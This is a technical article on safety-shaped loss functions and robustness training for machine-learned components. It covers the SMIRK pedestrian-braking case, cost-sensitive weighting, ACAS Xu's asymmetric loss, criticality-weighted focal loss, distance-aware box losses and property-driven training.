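# Safety-shaped loss functions and robustness training for machine-learned components

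## Loss functions, safety requirements and machine-learned components

A machine-learned component is a part of a larger system, and its behaviour comes from data instead of from a programmer's rules. Engineers use such components for tasks where nobody can write workable rules, such as telling a pedestrian from a traffic cone in a camera image. A neural network can learn the difference from many labelled pictures. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss function, which measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones. In their ordinary forms, loss functions do not account for how much harm an error could do. Safety-shaped loss functions and robustness training change the loss function or the training inputs to reduce the errors that can hurt people.

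### A detector that feeds a brake

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes a small and unusually well documented example. SMIRK is an emergency-braking system for a simulated car on a country road. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to collision. If that time falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A second network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training data. Hand-written rules then discard implausible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes at full power. The system is the whole chain from radar to brakes, and the pedestrian detector is the component that matters most here.

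A hazard is a behaviour or state of the system that can lead to harm. SMIRK's developers identified two hazards, failing to brake for a pedestrian and braking for nothing ("ghost braking"). Both can kill, but the driver may still be able to brake in the first case and can do almost nothing in the second. From each hazard, engineers derive safety requirements, which are limits on the component's behaviour. They make these requirements testable with performance criteria, each consisting of a measure and a threshold. SMIRK's detector must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and within 80 metres it must report no more than one false pedestrian per thousand images. The team adapted its thresholds from earlier publications, including an example in AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learned components.

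### Training on average loss

SMIRK's detector has about 7.5 million adjustable numbers, its parameters. Write $\theta$ for all of them together, $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output on an image $x$, $y$ for the correct answer and $\ell$ for the loss on a single example. With $n$ training examples, training looks for the $\theta$ that makes the average loss smallest:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

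Training usually uses gradient descent. For every parameter, the computer calculates how steeply $L$ would rise if that parameter increased slightly. The list of these slopes is the gradient, $\nabla L$. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers $L$, $\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats the process. Computing the gradient over the full data set would make each step slow, so in practice each step uses a small batch. SMIRK's developers used batches of eight images and went through the training data ten times.

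For yes-or-no answers the standard loss is cross-entropy. If $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to "pedestrian", and $y$ is 1 when a pedestrian is there and 0 otherwise, then

$$\ell(p,y)=-\big[\,y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\,\big]$$

If a pedestrian is present, a network that outputs $p=0.9$ has a cross-entropy loss of $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$, while one that outputs $p=0.1$ has a loss of $-\ln 0.1\approx 2.303$, about 22 times as much. Outputting $p=0.9$ for a lamp post also gives a loss of 2.303, so a miss and an equally confident false alarm have the same loss. For the same output, a pedestrian ten metres ahead and one ninety metres away also give the same loss, because the formula doesn't include distance or speed. Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger (2020), in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems*, attribute this to the purpose of most existing losses,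 including cross-entropy, which researchers designed to reach accurate models quickly.

Gradient descent cannot directly minimise the number of missed pedestrians, because that count has no useful gradient. A small change to one parameter almost always leaves the count unchanged, and otherwise makes it jump. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (Terven, Cordova-Esparza and colleagues, 2023) lists differentiability among the essential properties of a loss for this reason. Training therefore minimises a smooth substitute, and engineers judge the finished model by a separate performance metric. Engineers who want training to reduce harm must express harm in a form that has a useful gradient.

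### Where training sits in development

Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, divided the development of a component into four stages: data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. In their scheme, the requirements for the model come from those for the system, and engineers use the model's requirements to derive the error function that training minimises. Their guidance for practitioners, *Sufficiency of the learning process*, calls for training against an objective "that reflects the requirements for the model". It also provides for a "performance deficit report" to show the people who manage the data where the model falls short. An off-the-shelf loss reflects the requirement only if the requirement is average accuracy. SMIRK's developers kept the default loss of the software they used and dealt with safety through the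 data, the thresholds and the anomaly detector.

Each stage needs its own data. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters, validation data to compare versions of the model and tune its settings, and test data to estimate how it will perform on images not used for training or tuning. (Safety engineers use "validation" differently, to mean an independent check that the system meets its users' needs.) Safety-critical projects add verification data, which must not influence development. In SMIRK's case, engineers from a different company ran the verification test. The simulated pedestrians in it were a child, a businesswoman and a male construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training images.

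### Counting errors

A false negative is a pedestrian whom the detector misses, and a false positive is a report of a pedestrian who is not there. Two ratios summarise them, with TP, FN and FP standing for the numbers of true positives, false negatives and false positives:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN}\qquad\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct.

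Evaluating a pedestrian detector also requires a rule for when a predicted box counts as a detection. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Perfect overlap gives 1, and a box of the right size that sits a third of its width too far to one side gives 0.5, the most common threshold. Borg and colleagues show boxes that plainly contain a pedestrian but score only 0.3 or 0.4, so they count as false positives even though braking would have been the right response.

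Every detector also has a confidence threshold below which the software ignores its reports. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision avoids dependence on a single threshold by measuring the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold varies. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes of object, such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars. *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on the automated design of detectors, defines both mAP and a stricter variant that also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. The stricter score averages over objects, confidence thresholds, classes and degrees of overlap, so it can hide poor performance on particular objects or classes.

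### Equal averages, unequal harm

A hypothetical test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, 900 far away and 100 in the car's path. Two detectors each assign the correct answer a probability of $p=0.9$ for 950 pedestrians and $p=0.1$ for the other 50, which they get wrong. Detector A's errors are all on distant pedestrians, while detector B's are all on those in the car's path.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
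|---|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy | 0.215 | 0.215 |
| Recall, all 1,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Recall, 900 distant | 94.4% | 100% |
| Recall, 100 in the car's path | 100% | 50% |

Training on average loss does not favor A. A third detector that missed only 40 pedestrians, all of them in the car's path, would even score better than A, with an average loss of 0.193.

Real detectors rarely behave this badly, since near pedestrians are large in the image and easier to find, but average scores can still hide which pedestrians a detector misses and at what distance. SMIRK's developers chose a confidence threshold that met the limit of one false positive per thousand images on the validation data, but on the verification data the detector alone produced about two per thousand. Adding the anomaly detector reduced this to 0.15, but it also rejected correct detections of pedestrians. Misses within 50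 metres rose from 165 to 2,927, while misses between 50 and 80 metres stayed at 45. The anomaly detector, rather than the training loss, caused the added misses, nearly all of which involved the construction worker, whose count rose from 54 to 2,600. Average precision over the whole set fell only from 0.994 to 0.988, and the component still passed, with a near-range miss rate of 3.2% against the permitted 7%.

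Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured the effect on photographs of real streets. They trained 44 detectors, eleven for each of four designs, and scored them on the usual subset of the CityPersons benchmark. The score is an average of the miss rate (one minus recall) over nine permitted levels of false positives. They also looked separately at clearly visible pedestrians within 22 metres, the distance they calculated a car at 30 km/h needs for an emergency stop. The validation images contain 348 of these pedestrians and 1,269 clearly visible ones farther away, and the benchmark score mostly reflects performance on the more distant group.

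The ranking changed when only near pedestrians and false positives unrelated to any real pedestrian were counted. The design that had come second on the benchmark, with a miss rate of 10.5%, fell to last with 2.8%, and the one that had come last, with 11.6%, rose to second with 1.9%. The confidence intervals of these two just touch, and the same design won both rankings, so this is moderate evidence that the two measures rank designs differently. The difference matters because Feifel and colleagues had followed normal practice and kept the version with the best benchmark score from each training run. They also found that, with the threshold low enough to minimise the number of near pedestrians missed, no detector missed more than one of the 348, but even the detector with the fewest false positives reported a non-existent pedestrian in roughly every second image.

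The gap between detection performance and safety can be wider in single scenes. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a scene in which the detector has 100% precision but finds only five of nine objects. One of the four it misses is a cyclist at risk of a probably fatal collision, and the paper's safety score for the scene is zero. In a scenario from *EPSM* (2025), which proposes another safety metric, a car on a collision course goes undetected for 28 frames. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93, while the safety score drops from 0.74 to 0.04. Both papers chose their scenes to argue for a new metric, so these examples show that such gaps can occur but give little evidence of how often. *EPSM* reports that performance and safety go together in most scenarios.

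### Two senses of robustness

So far the test images have resembled the training images. A component is robust if it still performs acceptably when they do not. The term "robust" covers two rather different problems.

In one of them the input changes slightly. Engineers define a perturbation set $\mathcal{U}(x)$, the altered versions of an input $x$ over which the component must still behave correctly. A common choice, which the thesis *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) gives as an example, limits the change to each pixel:

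$$\mathcal{U}(x)=\{\,x' : |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon \text{ for every pixel } j\,\}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is, for example, 8 brightness steps out of 255, a person would hardly notice the difference, but a network may still change its answer. Inputs deliberately altered to cause this are called adversarial examples. The network is required to give the correct output for every input in the set.

The other problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can arise when snow falls, the manufacturer fits a new camera, or a car trained in European cities drives in an Asian one. Nobody can define a set of inputs that covers every such change, so claims about this kind of robustness rest on samples of changed conditions and on judgement about how well those samples represent the rest.

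Sources define "robustness" differently. Sämann and colleagues use it for disturbances of the input, such as noise or insects on the lens, and use "generalization" for changed conditions. The York guidance uses "robust" for flooded roads and failed sensors. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (2026) classifies robustness by intent, separating deliberate attacks from weather, noise and drift. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) notes that different communities' meanings of the word "overlap only a little". A safety engineer therefore cannot use a claim that a detector is robust unless it specifies the perturbation set or the conditions. SMIRK's robustness requirements, for instance, concern the pose, size and appearance of pedestrians, and its safety case excludes deliberate attacks.

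### The proposed remedies

The most direct approach is to weight errors by the harm they can do, so that a missed detection in a car's path is penalised more than one on a distant pavement. Another approach turns a written safety rule into a term of the loss, so that training reduces violations of the rule along with ordinary errors. Advocates of constraints object that training can sacrifice any such term for accuracy, so they set a safety level that the component must reach. Adversarial training searches the perturbation set for the most harmful version of each input and trains on that. Certified training minimises a proven upper bound on the worst-case loss, which can make it possible to prove that the component is robust. To address distribution shift, researchers train on varied or simulated conditions, hoping that the component will cope with new ones. Many safety engineers would start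 with the hazards of the whole system and derive from them the performance criteria that any training method must meet.

People who hold these positions disagree about how much safety training reduces ordinary accuracy and increases false alarms and computing time. They also disagree about whether it makes the system safer, since a component error doesn't always cause a system failure, and a system can fail without one. For example, in one of SMIRK's simulated tests, the detector recognised a running pedestrian in the first possible frame, but the car, which had been travelling at 16 metres per second, still hit the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second.

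## Weighting errors by the harm they can do

Since cross-entropy does not account for harm, an obvious fix is to weight each error by the harm it would do in use, which computer scientists call cost-sensitive learning. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the basic rule, which is to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost, even when another answer is more probable. For example, a bank can sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because fraud would cost it far more than annoying a customer.

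### From costs to a threshold

Suppose that a detector assigns an object ahead a probability $p$ of being a pedestrian. A miss costs $c_{FN}$, a false alarm costs $c_{FP}$, and correct answers cost nothing. A report is wrong with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Staying silent has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Reporting is at least as cheap when $(1-p)\,c_{FP}\le p\,c_{FN}$, which rearranges to

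$$p\;\ge\;p^*=\frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 20 times as harmful, the threshold drops to 1/21, or about 0.048, so the detector should report anything with at least roughly a one-in-twenty chance of being a pedestrian.

Engineers can train with ordinary cross-entropy and then lower the threshold to 0.048, or they can multiply the loss on every real pedestrian by 20 and leave the threshold at 0.5. In theory, both methods give the same decisions. Where the true probability of a pedestrian is $q$, the output that minimises the weighted loss is $20q/(20q+1-q)$, which reaches 0.5 when $q=1/21$, or about 0.048. Elkan proved that cutting the non-pedestrians in the training data to a twentieth of their number also moves the effective threshold from 0.5 to 0.048.

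Elkan nevertheless advised engineers to train on the data as given and apply the threshold afterwards. In the Bayesian classifiers and decision trees the paper analyses, changing the balance of examples had little effect on what the model learned.

That advice depends on accurate probabilities. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed threshold cannot guarantee error rates when a model is poorly calibrated, meaning that the events it rates at 5% do not happen about 5% of the time. Modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) notes, and recalibration corrects averages over groups of cases, so individual probabilities can still be wrong. Such errors matter even with a threshold as low as 0.048, because an overconfident network may assign 0.01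 to a pedestrian when the correct probability is 0.1.

Choosing a threshold cannot fix every error. Many safety-critical networks output a recommended manoeuvre or the position of a bounding box, so there is no single probability to compare with $p^*$. The harm from missing a pedestrian also varies with distance and speed, so one threshold for all pedestrians is too crude. These cases give engineers a better reason to include harm in the loss.

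### A network that advises aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn or strong right turn. Its designers calculated the advice in advance, balancing collisions against disruptive alerts, and stored the results in a table. The table covers 120 million situations, which differ in the distance, bearing, heading and speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In each situation, every advisory has a score, and the system issues the one with the highest. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is too much for certified avionics, so Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores in 2.4 megabytes, as described in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision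 Avoidance Systems*.

The usual loss for such a task is the squared difference between the predicted score and the true one. It gives accurate scores but does not ensure that they are in the right order. Suppose the best advisory scores −1.0 and the runner-up −1.2. A network that predicts −1.15 and −1.05 gives the wrong advice, while one that predicts −0.85 and −1.35 gives the right advice. Each score is off by 0.15 in both cases, so the squared error is identical.

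Julian and colleagues made the loss asymmetric. With $e$ for the predicted score minus the true one, and a factor $c>1$, it has the form

$$\ell(e)=\begin{cases}4c\,e^2 & \text{best advisory, score too low}\\ c\,e^2 & \text{any other advisory, score too high}\\ e^2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The factor of 4 compensates for the four other advisories that accompany each best one. With the asymmetric loss, small errors tend to fall in the direction that leaves the advice unchanged. The network reproduced the table's turning advisories 90–94% of the time when trained with this loss, compared with 72–74% when trained with ordinary squared error.

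In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table it had learned from. Julian and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the network's smoother interpolation between the table's entries. They did not simulate a network trained on ordinary squared error, so the asymmetric loss's contribution to safety is unknown.

The single network ran 50 times slower than the table, so Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small ones, and near-collisions rose to 1.85 per 10,000, against 1.47 for an updated table. Removing an abrupt jump in the training scores brought the rate down to 1.56. The asymmetric loss caused another problem by widening the score gap between the best advisory and the rest. In operation, ACAS Xu adjusts the scores slightly, for example to stop strong alerts from ending too early, and with the wider gap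 these adjustments could no longer change the advice as intended. Julian and colleagues retrained the networks using the best advisory after adjustment as the correct answer, and the rate fell to 1.45. The networks still changed turning direction slightly more often than the table (3.1% against 2.7%).

The asymmetric loss weights errors only partly by harm. Its weights depend on whether an error could change the advice, and they reflect the danger of that change only through the table's scores. Copying the table faithfully also doesn't guarantee that aircraft stay apart. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tracked the aircraft and advisories over time and found an early neural-network version unsafe, even with perfect sensors and instant compliance. Other researchers have checked these networks against logical rules, such as always alerting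 when an intruder is near.

### Pedestrians in immediate danger

For pedestrian detection, the usual starting point is the focal loss. A detector examines a great many candidate positions in each image, and nearly all of them are easy background. The focal loss reduces the influence of easy examples. With $p$ for the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer,

$$FL(p)=-\alpha\,(1-p)^{\gamma}\ln p$$

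where $\alpha$ is a fixed weight and $\gamma$, normally 2, controls the reduction. At $p=0.9$ the factor $(1-p)^2$ cuts the loss to a hundredth, while at $p=0.1$ it leaves 81% of it.

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, made this reduction depend on how much danger each pedestrian is in. They start with the pedestrian's reachable set at time $t$, which contains every position the pedestrian could have reached by then, however unlikely, under an assumed model of how people move. The car's reachable set follows its lane. The time to collision is the earliest $t$ at which the two sets overlap, which is the soonest a collision could happen.

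A slow car has a small reachable set, and a pedestrian standing right beside it can come out as safe. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore add distance. Both quantities become scores between 0 and 1, which fall slowly at first and then faster:

$$\kappa_c=1-\left(\frac{t}{t_{max}}\right)^2,\qquad \kappa_d=1-\left(\frac{d}{d_{max}}\right)^2,\qquad \kappa=\frac{2\kappa_c+\kappa_d}{3}$$

Here $t$ is the time to collision, $d$ is the distance, and $t_{max}$ and $d_{max}$ are the limits beyond which a pedestrian no longer counts as critical. A pedestrian at half the maximum distance and a quarter of the maximum time has $\kappa_d=0.75$ and $\kappa_c\approx0.94$, which gives a criticality of $\kappa\approx0.88$.

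The last step replaces the exponent $\gamma$ with $\gamma-\kappa$. The exponent stays at 2 for a pedestrian in no danger and falls to 1 for one in the greatest danger. The training labels supply the positions and speeds, so the finished detector does not need to calculate criticality.

The new exponent multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^{-\kappa}$. At $\kappa=1$ the loss grows tenfold for a pedestrian whom the network already detects with $p=0.9$, doubles at $p=0.5$, and rises by only 11% at $p=0.1$. Gradient descent follows the slope of the loss, and at $p=0.1$ the slope with respect to the network's raw score is about 8% smaller than before. The change therefore acts mostly on pedestrians whom the network already partly detects, and adds almost nothing for those it misses badly.

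Lyssenko and colleagues tested the loss on nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recorded driving scenes, with two standard detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS. They counted a pedestrian as critical if the time to collision was under 1.7 seconds, roughly the braking time at 30 miles per hour, and the distance was under 20 metres. Only 159 pedestrians in the validation data, about 2%, were critical. The numbers below are derived from the published recall.

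| Detector and loss | Critical pedestrians found, of 159 | Critical recall | Precision, all pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet, focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 140 | 0.881 | 0.782 |
| RetinaNet, focal loss, $\gamma=1$ | 143 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| RetinaNet, safety-adapted | 144 | 0.906 | 0.778 |
| RetinaNet, distance only | 144 | 0.906 | 0.721 |
| RetinaNet, time to collision only | 146 | 0.918 | 0.741 |
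| FCOS, focal loss, $\gamma=2$ | 146 | 0.918 | 0.316 |
| FCOS, focal loss, $\gamma=1$ | 132 | 0.830 | 0.320 |
| FCOS, safety-adapted | 151 | 0.950 | 0.322 |
| FCOS, distance only | 151 | 0.950 | 0.291 |
| FCOS, time to collision only | 147 | 0.925 | 0.315 |

With the safety-adapted loss, RetinaNet detected four more critical pedestrians and FCOS detected five more. Average precision barely changed, and recall for pedestrians in no danger fell by less than one percentage point. For FCOS, critical recall rose even among heavily occluded pedestrians, so the gain did not come only from easy cases.

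A difference of four or five people is small, and chance variation between training runs could account for it, since Lyssenko and colleagues give one figure for each loss and did no repeated runs. With RetinaNet, lowering $\gamma$ to 1 for all pedestrians, which uses no information about danger, came within one pedestrian of the new loss and raised fewer false alarms. With FCOS, the same change clearly made results worse, so the criticality score did seem to matter there. Distance alone matched the combined score on critical recall for both detectors, but with lower precision. The reachable sets may therefore be more complex than the task needs, and Lyssenko and colleagues accept that distance can be a reasonable substitute for some models.

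The loss also covers only one of SMIRK's two hazards. Lyssenko and colleagues left false positives for later work because a false detection has no real pedestrian whose position and speed could be used to calculate its criticality. About two in three of FCOS's detections were false under every loss. A car could not brake on detections that unreliable, so the high recall figures are a poor guide to performance at a usable operating point.

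Lyssenko and colleagues did not compare their loss with Elkan's remedy, which here would mean lowering the confidence threshold for nearby objects. Feifel and colleagues' low-threshold results suggest that lowering the threshold would compete well with the loss on misses, but not on false alarms.

### Boxes that err towards the car

A detector can find an object, such as a truck, but misplace it. If the predicted box is a metre too far away, the planning software treats the nearest metre of the truck as free road. Intersection over union scores this the same as an error of a metre in the other direction, so researchers have designed several loss functions to account for the difference.

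Cheng (2020), in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*, divided the space around the car by criticality, based on what the car's other components could handle. Cheng gave the critical area its own criteria for bounding-box quality, missed objects and robustness, and used a specialised loss to reflect them. The work was mainly conceptual, with details given for one laser-based detector.

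Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, started from the explicit requirement that, from the car's viewpoint, a predicted box must cover the whole object and be no farther away than the object is. Their loss includes the share of the true box that the prediction leaves uncovered. On its own, this term would reward enormous boxes, so they gave it a weight of 0.2 and an ordinary accuracy loss the remaining 0.8. On a small version of nuScenes and on simulated parking scenes, the new loss raised their safety score and left mean average precision roughly unchanged. They left open whether the car as a whole would be safer.

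Their next proposal, which Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, set out, gives more weight to the near side of each object. A point at distance $\rho$ from the car gets the weight $(\rho_G/\rho)^{\alpha}$, where $\rho_G$ is the distance to the object's centre. The measure is then

$$\text{EC-IoU}=\frac{\text{weighted area of the overlap}}{\text{weighted area of the object}+\text{area of the prediction outside it}}$$

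If an object stretches from 8 to 12 metres straight ahead and is treated as a line, predictions one metre too near and one metre too far both have an ordinary IoU of 0.6. With $\alpha=2$, the near one scores 0.66 and the far one 0.54, so training pushes predicted boxes towards the car. On the KITTI driving benchmark, a detector trained this way could also achieve higher mean average precision than one trained on ordinary IoU.

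The most recent version has the best evidence that such a loss can affect driving. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) first used the loss to fine-tune two camera-based detectors for six passes through nuScenes. A combined accuracy and safety score rose from 64.2 to 65.4 for one detector and from 64.1 to 64.8 for the other, and ordinary accuracy improved slightly. They then added the loss to SparseDrive, a model that learns detection and route planning together. The share of planned paths that would have hit something fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with $\alpha=2$, and to 0.078% with $\alpha=4$, which is a reduction of nearly 30%. SparseDrive's general detection score dropped by about one point.

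These figures are averages over ten training runs, which is better than most of this literature, but Liao and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied, and a collision rate near one in a thousand is based on few collisions. The scenes are recordings, so other road users cannot react to the model's plans. SparseDrive's original detection loss has no overlap term, and Liao and colleagues did not try adding plain IoU, so some of the gain may come from adding any overlap term rather than from the weighting. The further improvement from $\alpha=2$ to $\alpha=4$ hints that the weighting itself helps.

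### Whether weights survive long training

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, raised a more basic objection. Weights on training examples matter when a model cannot classify every example correctly, because they influence which ones it gets wrong. A large neural network can often classify them all correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to influence.

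Training still continues after that point, since more extreme outputs reduce the loss further. For an example on the correct side, cross-entropy is roughly $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the distance of the network's raw score from the decision boundary. A weight $w$ turns this into

$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

so a weight of 20 amounts to subtracting $\ln 20\approx3$ from the margin. That is a large change when margins are around 5 and a trivial one when they have grown to 300. For simple linear models, earlier theory had shown that the final boundary depends only on where the training examples lie, whatever their weights.

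Byrd and Lipton tested this on real networks. They trained classifiers on 5,000 pictures of cats and 5,000 of dogs, weighting one animal up to 256 times as heavily as the other, in both directions. The weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but had no clear effect after 1,000 passes through the data. On an average test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label, slightly more than the 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting values. They found the same pattern in language data. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments and reached the same conclusion.

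Later theory has mostly explained the effect instead of disputing it. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) derives it from the way gradient descent favours large margins. But real training stops after a finite number of steps, and *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can then still matter by changing the margin.

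Byrd and Lipton's results are also consistent with this. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model Byrd and Lipton tested for three or four passes over the training data, but under the more extreme weights the effect took over 100 passes to settle. Training with the safety-adapted focal loss lasted about four passes, and training with the 2026 box loss lasted six, or ten with SparseDrive, so these experiments probably stopped while the weights still worked. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton object that the real strength of a safety weight then depends on settings unrelated to safety. Removing examples of one class from the training data, by contrast, had a clear and lasting effect.

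The objection applies less directly to the safety-adapted focal loss, which changes the exponent $\gamma$. For confident correct answers with margin $m$, the focal loss is roughly $e^{-(\gamma+1)m}$. Lowering $\gamma$ from 2 to 1 replaces $3m$ with $2m$, and that ratio stays the same however large the margins become. This suggests that the effect lasts, but Lyssenko and colleagues did not train long enough to test it.

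### Weighting during training or afterwards

Even when a weight keeps its effect, training may be the wrong stage to apply it. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested Elkan's advice on modern networks. They trained one set of networks with a loss that weighted a chosen class, such as pneumonia on chest X-rays, 99 to 1. They trained another set with ordinary cross-entropy, then converted its outputs with the formula for the ideal weighted prediction. They scored both sets on the weighted loss, which the first set had been trained to minimise.

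The networks trained without error weights had a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, including 0.749 against 0.805 for pneumonia and 0.024 against 0.033 for cat pictures. The effect on final decisions was smaller, visible for pneumonia but absent for two of the other lung and heart conditions. Leaving the error weights out altogether was worse than training with them, so they still had to be used at some stage.

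Autor and colleagues attribute this to the effect of a heavy weight on learning. With a weight of 99, the ideal output is 0.92 for an X-ray with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50% chance. Because these outputs are so close, learning to tell such patients apart barely reduces the loss. It reduces ordinary cross-entropy more, and engineers can account for the harm of each error once the network has learned the distinction.

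This is the best evidence against weighting the loss when the harm from an error depends only on the class. It carries over less well to a pedestrian detector. Adjusting the outputs after training requires knowing the harm each possible error could do while the car is driving, which depends on the distance and speed of every candidate object. A car with radar has good estimates of these, but a car with a single camera has to infer them. A weighted loss needs distances and speeds only for the training data. For uncertain detections, where Autor and colleagues find that weighting does most of its damage, the weights in the safety-adapted loss are also far milder than 99 to 1.

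### Who chooses the weights

All these methods use numbers that someone chose. Lyssenko and colleagues weight time to collision twice as heavily as distance because they consider it the better measure of risk, but they do not derive the ratio from accident data. Liao and colleagues chose 0.2 for one loss and tried exponents of 2 and 4 for another. Such choices have large effects. Weighting misses 5, 20 or 99 times as heavily as false alarms gives thresholds of 0.167, 0.048 and 0.01, respectively.

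Some of the disagreement is ethical. Many engineers would give extra weight to pedestrians and cyclists, but Liao and colleagues argued in 2022 that a car should avoid hitting anything and that no class of object should count for more. People can also confuse the reasons for a weight. As Autor and colleagues point out, a ratio of 99 to 1 might reflect the harm of a missed pneumonia or merely the rarity of pneumonia in the data, and a team that corrects for rarity may believe it has accounted for harm.

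The right ratio also depends on the system around the component. A ratio of 20 to 1 in favour of avoiding misses would be hard to defend for SMIRK, because the driver is a backup against misses but not against ghost braking. A driverless car has no such backup. If tracking software carries objects over from one image to the next, missing an object in one image may do no harm, while missing it in ten in a row could be fatal. A loss that scores each image separately cannot account for this difference.

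No weight, even one based on a well-founded ratio, guarantees that a detector will meet a miss-rate limit such as SMIRK's 7%, because training can always result in more misses if performance improves enough elsewhere. Engineers who rely on weights have to train the network, measure its misses, change the weight and train again.

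## Turning a written safety rule into a loss term

A weight changes how much an error on a training example counts, but it adds no information about situations missing from the data. Engineers often know rules that also cover those situations. For example, the 1 and the 6 on a die are never visible together because they are on opposite faces. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network learns this rule from examples. They trained a small network to name the visible faces in 272 photographs of dice, none of which showed two opposite faces. They then used a formal verifier, a program that tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a region. It could prove for only 12% of the test photographs that no tiny change to the pixels would make the network report two opposite faces.

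Results like this are the main argument for property-driven training, which adds the rule to the loss. The argument is strongest for dangerous situations. Recording thousands of near-collisions is dangerous, so data are scarcest where errors do the most harm, but a written rule still covers those cases.

### A rule as part of the objective

Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, work with rules of the form "for every input in this region, the output satisfies Q":

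$$\forall x:\; P(x)\Rightarrow Q\big(f_\theta(x)\big)$$

$P$ describes the region and $Q$ is a condition on the network's output. The rules for ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, fit this form well. One is that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is dangerously close. Here $P$ is an upper limit on the distance, and $Q$ is the condition that at least one of the four turning advisories, no matter which, scores higher than "clear of conflict".

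$P$ is easy to write for ACAS Xu because each input is a physical quantity. Engineers set a lower and an upper limit on each input, and the limits form a box. For example, a published rule about distant intruders applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second, and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

Training then minimises the ordinary prediction loss plus a weighted loss for the rule:

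$$\min_\theta\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\lambda\max_{x'\in R_i}V\big(f_\theta(x')\big)\Big]$$

$V$ measures how badly an output breaks the rule. $R_i$ is the region where the rule must hold, either the whole box or a small neighbourhood of the training example $x_i$. Each training step searches $R_i$ for the input whose output breaks the rule most, using the same kind of search as adversarial training, and gradient descent then reduces the violation there. The network therefore learns from inputs that nobody collected or labelled.

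The weight $\lambda$ raises the same problem as the harm weights. In the 2026 experiments, the software adjusted $\lambda$ so that the rule's gradient was always half as long as the prediction loss's gradient. This keeps either loss from dominating the other, but it doesn't account for how much harm a violation could do. The rule also remains a penalty, so training can still produce a model that violates it in some cases in exchange for accuracy.

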